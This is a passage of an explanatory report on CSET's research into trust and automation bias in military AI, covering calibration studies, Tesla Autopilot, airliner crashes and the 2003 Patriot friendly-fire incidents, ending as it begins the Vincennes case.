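# CSET's research on trust and automation bias in military AI

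## What the reports mean by trust, and why people trust machines too little or too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring or overruling a machine that would have done better than they did. Both mistakes matter to armed forces, which increasingly give soldiers software that sorts sensor data, picks out possible targets or proposes a course of action, and then count on a person to accept or reject the result. That review catches no errors if the person accepts everything, and the software is useless if they reject everything.

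The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has published two main reports on the problem. Georgetown opened the centre in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker with a long interest in the risks of advanced AI.

The earlier report, *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), grew out of a study of US military research spending. That study, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), examined the Pentagon's research budget for 2020 and found the theme of human-machine teaming nearly everywhere. Human-machine teaming aims to use intelligent machines as partners to their operators as well as tools. But the study found very little about whether operators would trust these partners. The word "trust" appeared in 18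 of the 789 research components related to autonomy and 11 of the 287 related to AI.

A word count is an imprecise measure. The report notes in a footnote that other programme descriptions used related words such as "reliability", "robustness" and "explainability", and the count could also have missed classified work. But those related words all describe properties of a machine, which fits the report's criticism that the Pentagon was trying to build trust into its systems while paying much less attention to the people who would have to trust them.

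*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concentrates on over-reliance, though it also discusses a case involving the Navy's AEGIS weapon system in which a bias against the automation did the harm. By then there had been hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed AI or other automated systems without proper training, clear information about the system's limits or rules for its use. The paper sets out to show that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or carry out a system's key action, cannot prevent all such accidents. In one example, which doesn't involve AI, the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 of the people who ran its branches were wrongfully prosecuted. Despite plenty of evidence against the software, those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

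### Trust and calibration

Konaev and colleagues define trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its assigned tasks. Trust in this sense is the user's attitude, so an engineer can make a system more reliable without making a particular soldier trust it more.

More trust is therefore not always better. CSET's researchers want calibration, which means trust that matches what the machine can do at that time and in that setting. They call too little trust a trust gap, which leaves a capable system unused or wrongly overruled. They call too much trust automation bias, which leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act on a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a machine's wrong alert or advice.

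A hypothetical example shows why calibration matters. Suppose software labels 100 aircraft on a radar operator's screen as friendly or hostile, and gets 90 right. Of its ten mistakes, six are hostile aircraft labelled friendly and four are friendly aircraft labelled hostile. An operator who accepts every label also gets 90 right, with six errors of omission and four of commission. An operator who ignores the labels and judges by eye, with 70 per cent accuracy, gets 70 right, so her trust gap leads to 20 more mistakes.

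Suppose software labels 100 aircraft and gets 90 right. An operator has time to examine 20 of them closely, and she labels 90 per cent of those correctly. She knows that the software does badly with low-flying aircraft, which she could not have learned from its overall accuracy. Of the 100 aircraft, 20 are flying low, and the software mislabels eight of them. She examines those 20 and gets 18 right, where the software got 12. She accepts the software's labels for the other 80, of which 78 are correct, so her total is 96. If she had instead examined 20 high-flying aircraft, where the software is almost always right, her total would have been 88 or 89, slightly worse than if she had checked nothing.

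Real users seldom reach 96. A person with a good automated aid usually scores between the person alone and the aid alone, according to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, and one likely reason is that some people trust the aid too little. People can also trust an aid too little and too much in the same task. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid advised people whether to manoeuvre left or right. They followed it 75.3 per cent of the time when it was correct and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong. They had some sense of when to doubt it, but they still often rejected correct advice and followed wrong advice.

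### Where trust comes from

Konaev and colleagues sort the influences on trust into dispositional, situational and learned. Dispositional trust comes from a person's age, personality or culture and exists before they encounter the machine. They cite an Ipsos poll of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. Gaps of that size within an alliance such as NATO would be a practical problem, since one country's commanders might act on output that another's would reject. The poll is not strong evidence, though. Konaev and colleagues concede that one respondent may have been thinking of Siri and another of the Terminator, and Americans were the most positive group in an older study of attitudes to robots.

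Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. People tend to over-trust a machine's recommendations in emergencies, under high stress and when doing several tasks at once, even when other indicators suggest that the machine is wrong. This is a problem for armies because combat combines all of these conditions.

Learned trust comes from experience. Several studies found that even skilled pilots and air traffic controllers, used to highly reliable automation, were worse at spotting a malfunction when the automation was in control than when they were working by hand. Training is part of that experience and can raise or lower trust. Konaev and colleagues see all three influences acting together in the Patriot air defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

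### Too little trust

Much of the evidence for under-trust comes from forecasting, where people continue to prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally predict better. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a name that comes from experiments Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Konaev and colleagues draw on these experiments, in which participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Participants were reluctant to use the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human.

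Konaev and colleagues argue that people trust machines too little because of what they expect from them. Users often begin with a high opinion of a machine, especially software that has no physical body. When it makes a mistake, the contrast with what they expected leads them to rate it lower than its record warrants. Mistakes early in a mission or a working relationship seem to reduce trust the most. People also dislike machines making morally weighty decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and a better track record may not remove that objection.

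When soldiers trust machines too little, the military wastes capability. The report's example is Squad X, an experimental programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Robots on the ground and in the air scouted ahead of infantry squads, AI combined their findings, and the soldiers received the result on handheld devices. A squad that does not believe this information gains nothing from it. But Konaev and colleagues themselves judged in 2021 that most machine learning systems were not ready for operations, because they coped badly with new situations and an enemy could trick them. A soldier who distrusted such a system might therefore have been right to do so. Showing a trust gap requires knowing how good the machine was. The forecasting experiments met this requirement because the experimenters could score the algorithm and the human against the same outcomes.

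### Too much trust

Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which 25 pilots trusted automation too much. In the test for errors of omission, the automation mishandled items such as an altitude clearance or a change of radio frequency without alerting the pilots, who missed 55 per cent of these failures. In the test for errors of commission, an automated warning indicated an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, and all of the pilots shut the engine down.

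The report cites this through a 1999 article by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, but that article's own experiment used students. The pilot study comes from an earlier paper, *Automation bias*, published in 1998 by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots were "glass-cockpit" pilots, used to aircraft whose instruments are computer screens. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. The magazine says "virtually all" of them shut the engine down, while the report gives the figure as 100 per cent.

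The shutdowns may not show bias. A 747 has four engines and flies safely on three, so shutting one down carries little risk, while ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. Konaev and colleagues raise this objection in a footnote, which they credit to their colleague Igor Mikolic-Torreira, and suggest that a single-engine jet would have made a fairer test. It is a good objection, and it makes the 100 per cent figure a poor measure of how strong the bias is. But the pilots did not defend themselves that way. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that confirmed the fire, though none had appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom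 memory". Pilots who had weighed the risks and shut the engine down as a precaution would not have needed those indicators to justify it.

The more experienced pilots were less likely to detect the automation's failures, which fits the idea that people stop checking a system after it has worked well for a long time. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but when the experimenters tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. The first result is a correlation, and it may be that careful people both feel more accountable and check more often.

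The simulator trial also had no group flying without the automation, so it could not show how many of the missed problems pilots would have missed anyway. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that included such a comparison. In it, 80 undergraduates worked through a simple flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Only half the students had an automated aid to prompt them. The aid gave no prompt for six events and wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right.

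| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The top row is the clearest evidence of automation bias in this literature. Students with an aid missed about 41 per cent of events, while students without one missed 3 per cent of the same events. The bottom row still shows a net benefit from the aid, because its correct prompts helped more than its failures hurt. Whether that benefit is worth the added misses depends on what is missed, since five more correct gauge readings would not make up for one airliner shot down.

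Skitka also asked the students how reliable the aid was. It had caught 94 per cent of events, but their average guess was about 81 per cent. Their answers showed too little trust in the aid, yet they still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect. This makes it hard to define trust as confidence, because a soldier might judge a machine's reliability accurately on a questionnaire and still approve everything it recommends. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, which looks more like a way of saving effort than a belief about the machine.

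It may also explain how algorithm aversion and automation bias can both occur. The forecasters had seen the algorithm make mistakes before they chose between it and a human, and either choice took the same effort. In the cockpit, the machine gave its answer first, and questioning that answer meant extra work during other tasks.

### Does this hold for AI?

Konaev and colleagues warn that most of this research concerns older automation, which followed scripted rules. A modern neural network produces its outputs in ways that its users, and often its makers, cannot follow. They think people might either defer more to such a sophisticated system or refuse to trust it because they cannot understand it.

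Later experiments mostly suggest that people defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. No AI was involved, so the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped the radiologists but had hurt the pilots, perhaps because the radiologists had spent their years reading mammograms, while the pilots had spent some of theirs getting used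 to automation.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites similar evidence from a randomised trial of physicians using a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, describes the largest test, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task and could accept or correct an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as the cockpit studies would predict. People with a favourable attitude to AI also caught fewer of the errors than sceptics did. The participants were not soldiers and were not in combat, but the result is stronger evidence for dispositional trust than the Ipsos survey, because it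 links what people think of AI to the mistakes they let through.

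## How a system's design and its user's expectations shape reliance

The Pentagon is trying to build trust into its machines, partly by making them more reliable and better able to explain their actions. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a supply convoy in which soldiers drive some trucks and software drives the others. A soldier in the convoy needs to know what a driverless truck will do if it meets an obstacle. She can find out only if engineers designed the truck from the start to provide that information in words she understands.

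Konaev and colleagues think this work is necessary but doubt that it is enough, partly because people differ. In an Army study of automated driving, researchers sorted people into four groups by personality, background and first impressions of the automation, and the groups responded to it differently. A display that helps one soldier may therefore not help another. Machines that keep learning in the field are also a problem, because a soldier's accurate understanding of one can become outdated without her noticing.

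### The robotic squad member

The Pentagon funded a series of experiments on how much information a robot should display to the people around it. The experiments used a simulated robotic mule, called the Autonomous Squad Member, that travels with soldiers on foot. Its display could show its current goal (return to base), its priority (save time) and the likely outcome (using extra fuel). Konaev and colleagues report that people understood the robot best when the display showed its intent, its reasoning and the likely outcome. Adding information about the robot's uncertainty did not raise trust any further.

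In one of the experiments, 60 people monitored the robot while also looking out for threats (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*). Participants understood the robot better and trusted it more when they used the more informative of four displays. The extra information did not add to their workload, which matches an earlier experiment (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*). A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found that information about a machine's reasoning generally improved operators' performance, but in some studies additional information made it worse.

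The finding that displaying the robot's uncertainty did not raise trust is hard to interpret. Konaev and colleagues cite other research in which people found machines more trustworthy, and performed better with them, when the machines gave uncertainty estimates. They suggest that the effect depends on the mission and the person. But if the aim is calibration, the finding does not count against displaying uncertainty. The display should sometimes lower trust, because the robot is more likely to be wrong when its uncertainty is high.

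The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the last experiment of the series, in which participants watched simulated soldiers and a robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread them and did the wrong thing. Participants who saw a mistake trusted the robot less than those who saw none, however much of its reasoning the display showed. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes, but they remained less confident in those ratings until the end of the experiment.

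### Explanation or reliability

Konaev and colleagues take this as a sign that reliability may matter more than explanation. They also cite an experiment on reconnaissance missions in which a capable robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The squad experiment supports this less firmly than it appears to. The robot always gave some account of its actions and their expected outcome, so the experiment compared a fuller explanation with a shorter one. The fuller explanation did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, a result that Konaev and colleagues leave out. It is also unclear whether the lost trust should be repaired, unless people now rate the robot below its actual record.

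Which kind of AI an army should buy depends partly on whether soldiers' trust comes from a system's reliability or its explanations. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, have a built-in explanation. In 2021 they were generally less accurate than deep learning, whose workings users cannot follow. If trust comes from reliability, the army should buy the more accurate system and worry less about explanations.

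But a soldier also needs to know when a reliable machine is wrong. Suppose a robot picks the best route on 95 days out of 100. A soldier who knows only that figure can't tell the good days from the bad ones, so she should follow the robot every day. But if its display shows one morning that the route depends on a bridge she saw destroyed an hour earlier, she knows the robot is wrong that day and can overrule it without trusting it any less in general.

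An experiment that measures only average trust would miss this benefit, because the average may not change if explanations raise a soldier's trust when the system performs well and lower it when it performs badly. Konaev and colleagues also note that explanations have limits, since machines have difficulty detecting their own mistakes and the most detailed displays are not always the easiest to use. They call for more research on how explanation and reliability interact.

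### What drivers expected of Autopilot

The robot experiments varied the machine and its display, while Kahn and colleagues look for the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation. The user level covers what people know about a technology and how confident they are in it and in themselves. The design level covers the interface and the feedback it gives. The organisational level, which they illustrate with Army and Navy air defence, covers training, rules and doctrine. Someone can intervene at each level. For example, a company can inform its customers, an engineer can change a display and a commander can rewrite the rules. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, workload and stress also matter but leave them outside the paper's scope, which is a large omission for a framework meant to help armed forces.

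Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's Autopilot as their case for the user level. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the car in front, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Many drivers get such features with a new car or through an over-the-air update that comes with written notes, and nobody tests their understanding. Kahn and colleagues cite studies in which drivers misunderstood or misused driver assistance after only a few encounters. In another study, drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable.

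In 2016 a driver in Florida died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky and the car hit it. Kahn and colleagues write that investigators found the driver had been watching a movie, but they cite the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, rather than an accident report. They class the case as an error of omission, which fits because the car gave no alert about the trailer and the driver did not react in time. But the driver had also ignored several correct alerts to keep hands on the wheel, which suggests too much trust in the steering and too little in the warnings.

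Kahn and colleagues conclude that the gap between what users believe a system can do and what it can actually do leads to harm. One of their examples suggests that knowing how a system should be used is not enough to prevent that harm. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was "not a recommended use".

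The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put much of the blame on the design. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

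| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

Foreseeable driver misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving that it encouraged confidence, but its checks on the driver's attention were weak. The Tesla case therefore involves technical design as much as user error. The crashes show that many drivers failed to provide the supervision Autopilot depended on. Determining whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall would require crash rates with and without it, which the crash count doesn't provide.

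According to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the regulator began meeting with the company about these concerns on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla recalled about two million cars, which it fixed with a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, made the automatic steering simpler to turn on and off, and added checks when a driver turned it on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to the feature. Tesla required no training, and owners could skip the written summary.

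NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with recorded injuries, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the fix, which drivers could easily reverse. The regulator had also tested cars with the driver-monitoring camera obscured. It found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla tried to do as little as it could get away with.

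By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not show whether the drivers now pay more attention, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a decision on that.

### Airbus, Boeing and three crashes

Kahn and colleagues use aviation to argue that a poor interface can mislead even airline pilots, who have far more training than car owners and whose employers monitor them. They compare the two main makers of large airliners, which disagree about whether the pilot or the automation should have final control.

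Airbus sets hard limits to protect against pilots' mistakes. Pilots can manoeuvre freely within safe flight conditions, but the computers block any command that would damage the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing sets soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the computer in case it is wrong. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach works if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

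Car designers face the same choice, and Tesla's Autopilot lets the driver override the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that a Tesla driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman.

Boeing's principles included designing for what pilots already knew from training and experience, but the 737 Max departed from the company's usual approach. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing did not explain it to them well.

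On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots raised it, until the aircraft crashed. The same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a third 737 Max narrowly avoided crashing. Boeing had sent airlines guidance on the fault after the first crash, so the crews did not all have the same information. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots on all three flights reacted differently from how Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the danger.

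Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice made its speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot shut off. Without reliable readings, the computers also stopped enforcing the hard limit that normally prevents a stall. The crew, now flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but so did many other alerts, which made it very hard to work out what was happening. The crew did not act on the warning, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic.

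### Were the crashes automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues sort the Tesla and Patriot cases into errors of omission and commission, but not the airliner cases, which do not seem to fit either category. The 737 Max crews spent their last minutes fighting the software's wrong action rather than going along with it. If anyone relied on something too much, it was Boeing, which counted on pilots to respond in a particular way when MCAS went wrong. The crashes are therefore an example of the human in the loop failing without automation bias.

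On Air France 447, the machine gave a correct stall warning and the crew failed to follow it, so the case fits neither type of error. Their mistake looks more like too little trust in the warning, or confusion among too many alerts.

Kahn and colleagues can reply that they also make a broader claim, that design steers people towards certain errors, of which automation bias is only one. They mention the false missile alert sent to people in Hawaii, which they trace to a menu whose options were hard to tell apart. Nobody relied too much on automation there, but the design still made the mistake more likely. The crashes are good evidence for this broader claim. Pilots could override MCAS but did not know how, and the Airbus cockpit presented the most important warning among many others.

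Kahn and colleagues also argue that automation can erode skill. The better an autopilot flies, the less often pilots handle difficult situations themselves, and the less prepared they are when it hands over control. This kind of over-reliance builds up over years, and it could affect even a pilot who is suspicious of the autopilot. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of concerns that analysts raised after the Air France 447 crash. A better test would compare how pilots with different amounts of recent practice at manual flying cope with the same failure. Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against the accidents that automation prevents, and Kahn and colleagues accept that automation has made flying much safer overall.

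The distinction matters because someone with automation bias needs to doubt the machine more, while the Air France crew needed to believe their plane's stall warning.

### When the pilot should keep out of the loop

Human intervention can add risk. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, pilots must keep their hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle the jet needs to clear the deck safely, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. In its flight manual, the Navy instructs pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. Pilots remain responsible for the aircraft even though they are not directly controlling it.

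Kahn uses the example to argue that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Ordering pilots to keep their hands off works for catapult launches because the launches are short and much alike, so the Navy can compare how often the computer and its pilots get them right. Without such a record, a commander cannot know whether the order would prevent or cause accidents.

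## How the Army and the Navy taught crews to rely on similar weapons differently

During a catapult launch, the Navy rather than the pilot decides how far to rely on the machine. Kahn and colleagues study such decisions at the organisational level of their framework by comparing two air defence systems, the Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based AEGIS. Both use radar to detect and follow objects in the sky, each called a "track", and can guide missiles to shoot them down.

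Before anyone fires, the crew or the software has to decide whether a track is a friend or an enemy. Both systems use much the same evidence: the track's position, speed, electronic emissions and answer to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Crews can weigh this evidence themselves or hand more and more of the work to the software.

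| Who does what | Patriot | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| The crew identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software labels each track friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM (Standard Missile) doctrine |
| Software fires at threats that meet set criteria, and a person can stop it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

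Kahn and colleagues treat Patriot and AEGIS as a study of how an organisation shapes its users because the two systems' modes match so closely, but the systems are less alike than they appear in the table. AEGIS crews can switch on several identification functions separately. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes Patriot's automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence it. Kahn and colleagues also take their description of Patriot's modes from a 1987 Army manual, which dates from a year before the Army began upgrading Patriot to shoot at ballistic missiles.

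### How automatic mode became the Army's default

Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are much easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

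That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Hawley argues that the Army's pride in this performance turned into complacency. He urged the people developing the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode, but without success. In its 2002 guidance, the Army told crews to fight in automatic mode by default.

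The Army had a good reason for this. In the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, the Army points out that a crew has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. But that only justifies acting quickly when the classification is right. It doesn't help a crew when the software has misclassified a friendly jet.

Training made crews more dependent on the software's labels. Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened, according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that an Army board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews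 "trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the training never included this information.

Konaev and colleagues count the operators' youth and low rank among the dispositional influences on their trust. Hawley's account suggests that the influence was also organisational, because the Army tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions.

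### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both of its crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track by IFF, got no answer, and fired.

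The battery's crew lacked most of the information that might have corrected their mistake. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its own crew, probably a power failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF used by all coalition aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

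In another incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, without killing or injuring anyone, according to the U.S. Army. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. Kahn and colleagues count this as one of three Patriot friendly-fire incidents, as does the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense. The error was of a different kind, though, because the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and no Patriot crew accepted a wrong recommendation to fire.

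On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a mission over Baghdad. Konaev and colleagues describe what happened when they approached the Patriot batteries in central Iraq:

1. Patriot misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile and raised a false alarm.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries under him to "bring your launchers to ready".
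3. The system was in automatic engagement mode, so a few seconds after the launchers became ready, it fired.
4. The shot destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

According to Hawley, the launchers were not ready because, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a human check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher back to ready. In Hawley's account, the tactical director meant his order to ready the launchers only as preparation. He either did not know or did not remember, in the heat of the moment, that the batteries would fire as soon as a launcher was available.

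The director could still have stopped the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command, which ran the war, took no disciplinary action.

### Who decided to fire

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents, Patriot was only in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Patriot fired at friendly aircraft in just two of the incidents, and the public record leaves some doubt about both.

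Their description fits the Tornado better. The British inquiry and Central Command both found that the Patriot crew launched the missile, and Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British inquiry does not specify which mode the system was in, and Hawley attributes both shoot-downs to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

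Konaev and colleagues follow Hawley in describing the shot at the F/A-18 as automatic. In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions may describe the same order, since Hawley calls the instruction to ready the launchers tantamount to an order to engage, but they differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account has some weight because his laboratory had studied documents from the boards of inquiry, although he published it almost 14 years after the event.

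Central Command also found that each report made the operators more confident in the others. That confidence may have been misplaced. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and if the same interference affected both batteries, the second report gave little further evidence that the track was real.

Kahn and colleagues' main point holds despite the uncertainty about modes. Most likely, a person fired at the Tornado and the software fired at the F/A-18, but both shots followed from a wrong label that nobody managed to correct. A person who approves the machine's choice without any other information adds no independent check. Kahn and colleagues quote Hawley's description of a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained staff as "de facto a fully automated system".

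It is less clear whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. They made an error of commission, but they had looked for other evidence, and the missing IFF reply matched the software's classification. They believed a missile was about to hit them. Better-trained operators might have noticed something odd about the track or risked waiting a few more seconds, but they would still have lacked access to most of the information that could have changed their minds.

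The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF performance and weak links between air defence systems as well as over-trust. Kahn and colleagues credit the Board with a "Swiss cheese" account, in which several human and machine failures lined up. That phrase does not appear in the Board's public summary, but the summary does describe a similar "complex chain of events and failures".

### How much trust Patriot had earned

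The Board's figures give a rough idea of how far crews should have trusted Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one fatal mistake per 20,000 sorties, but two in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

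A crew would have been right to think that Patriot almost never misidentified an aircraft, but a crew that sees a missile symbol on the screen needs to know how often such symbols turn out to be friendly aircraft. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles in the air, even a very low error rate could produce a large share of false alarms. The calculation is crude, because many sorties went nowhere near a Patriot, and the 18 per cent figure leaves out tracks that the software misclassified but nobody fired at.

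Trust also had benefits. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles, which the coalition feared might carry chemical warheads, caused damage or deaths. Crews who doubted every symbol might not have shot down the two aircraft, but they might also have let a missile through.

### The Navy and Iran Air Flight 655

Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy as favouring its sailors' judgement over automation. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track on an AEGIS ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy warns sailors in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment may not be working properly.

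The manual is weak evidence of what AEGIS crews believed in 1988, when one crew shot down an airliner. The Navy published it three years later, and its warning may be a lesson from that disaster. The manual also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, so its advice does not amount to restraint. A sailor who followed that rule might have treated the Tornado just as the Patriot crew did.

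On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for military aircraft. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer its warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and he shot the airliner down, killing nearly 300 people.

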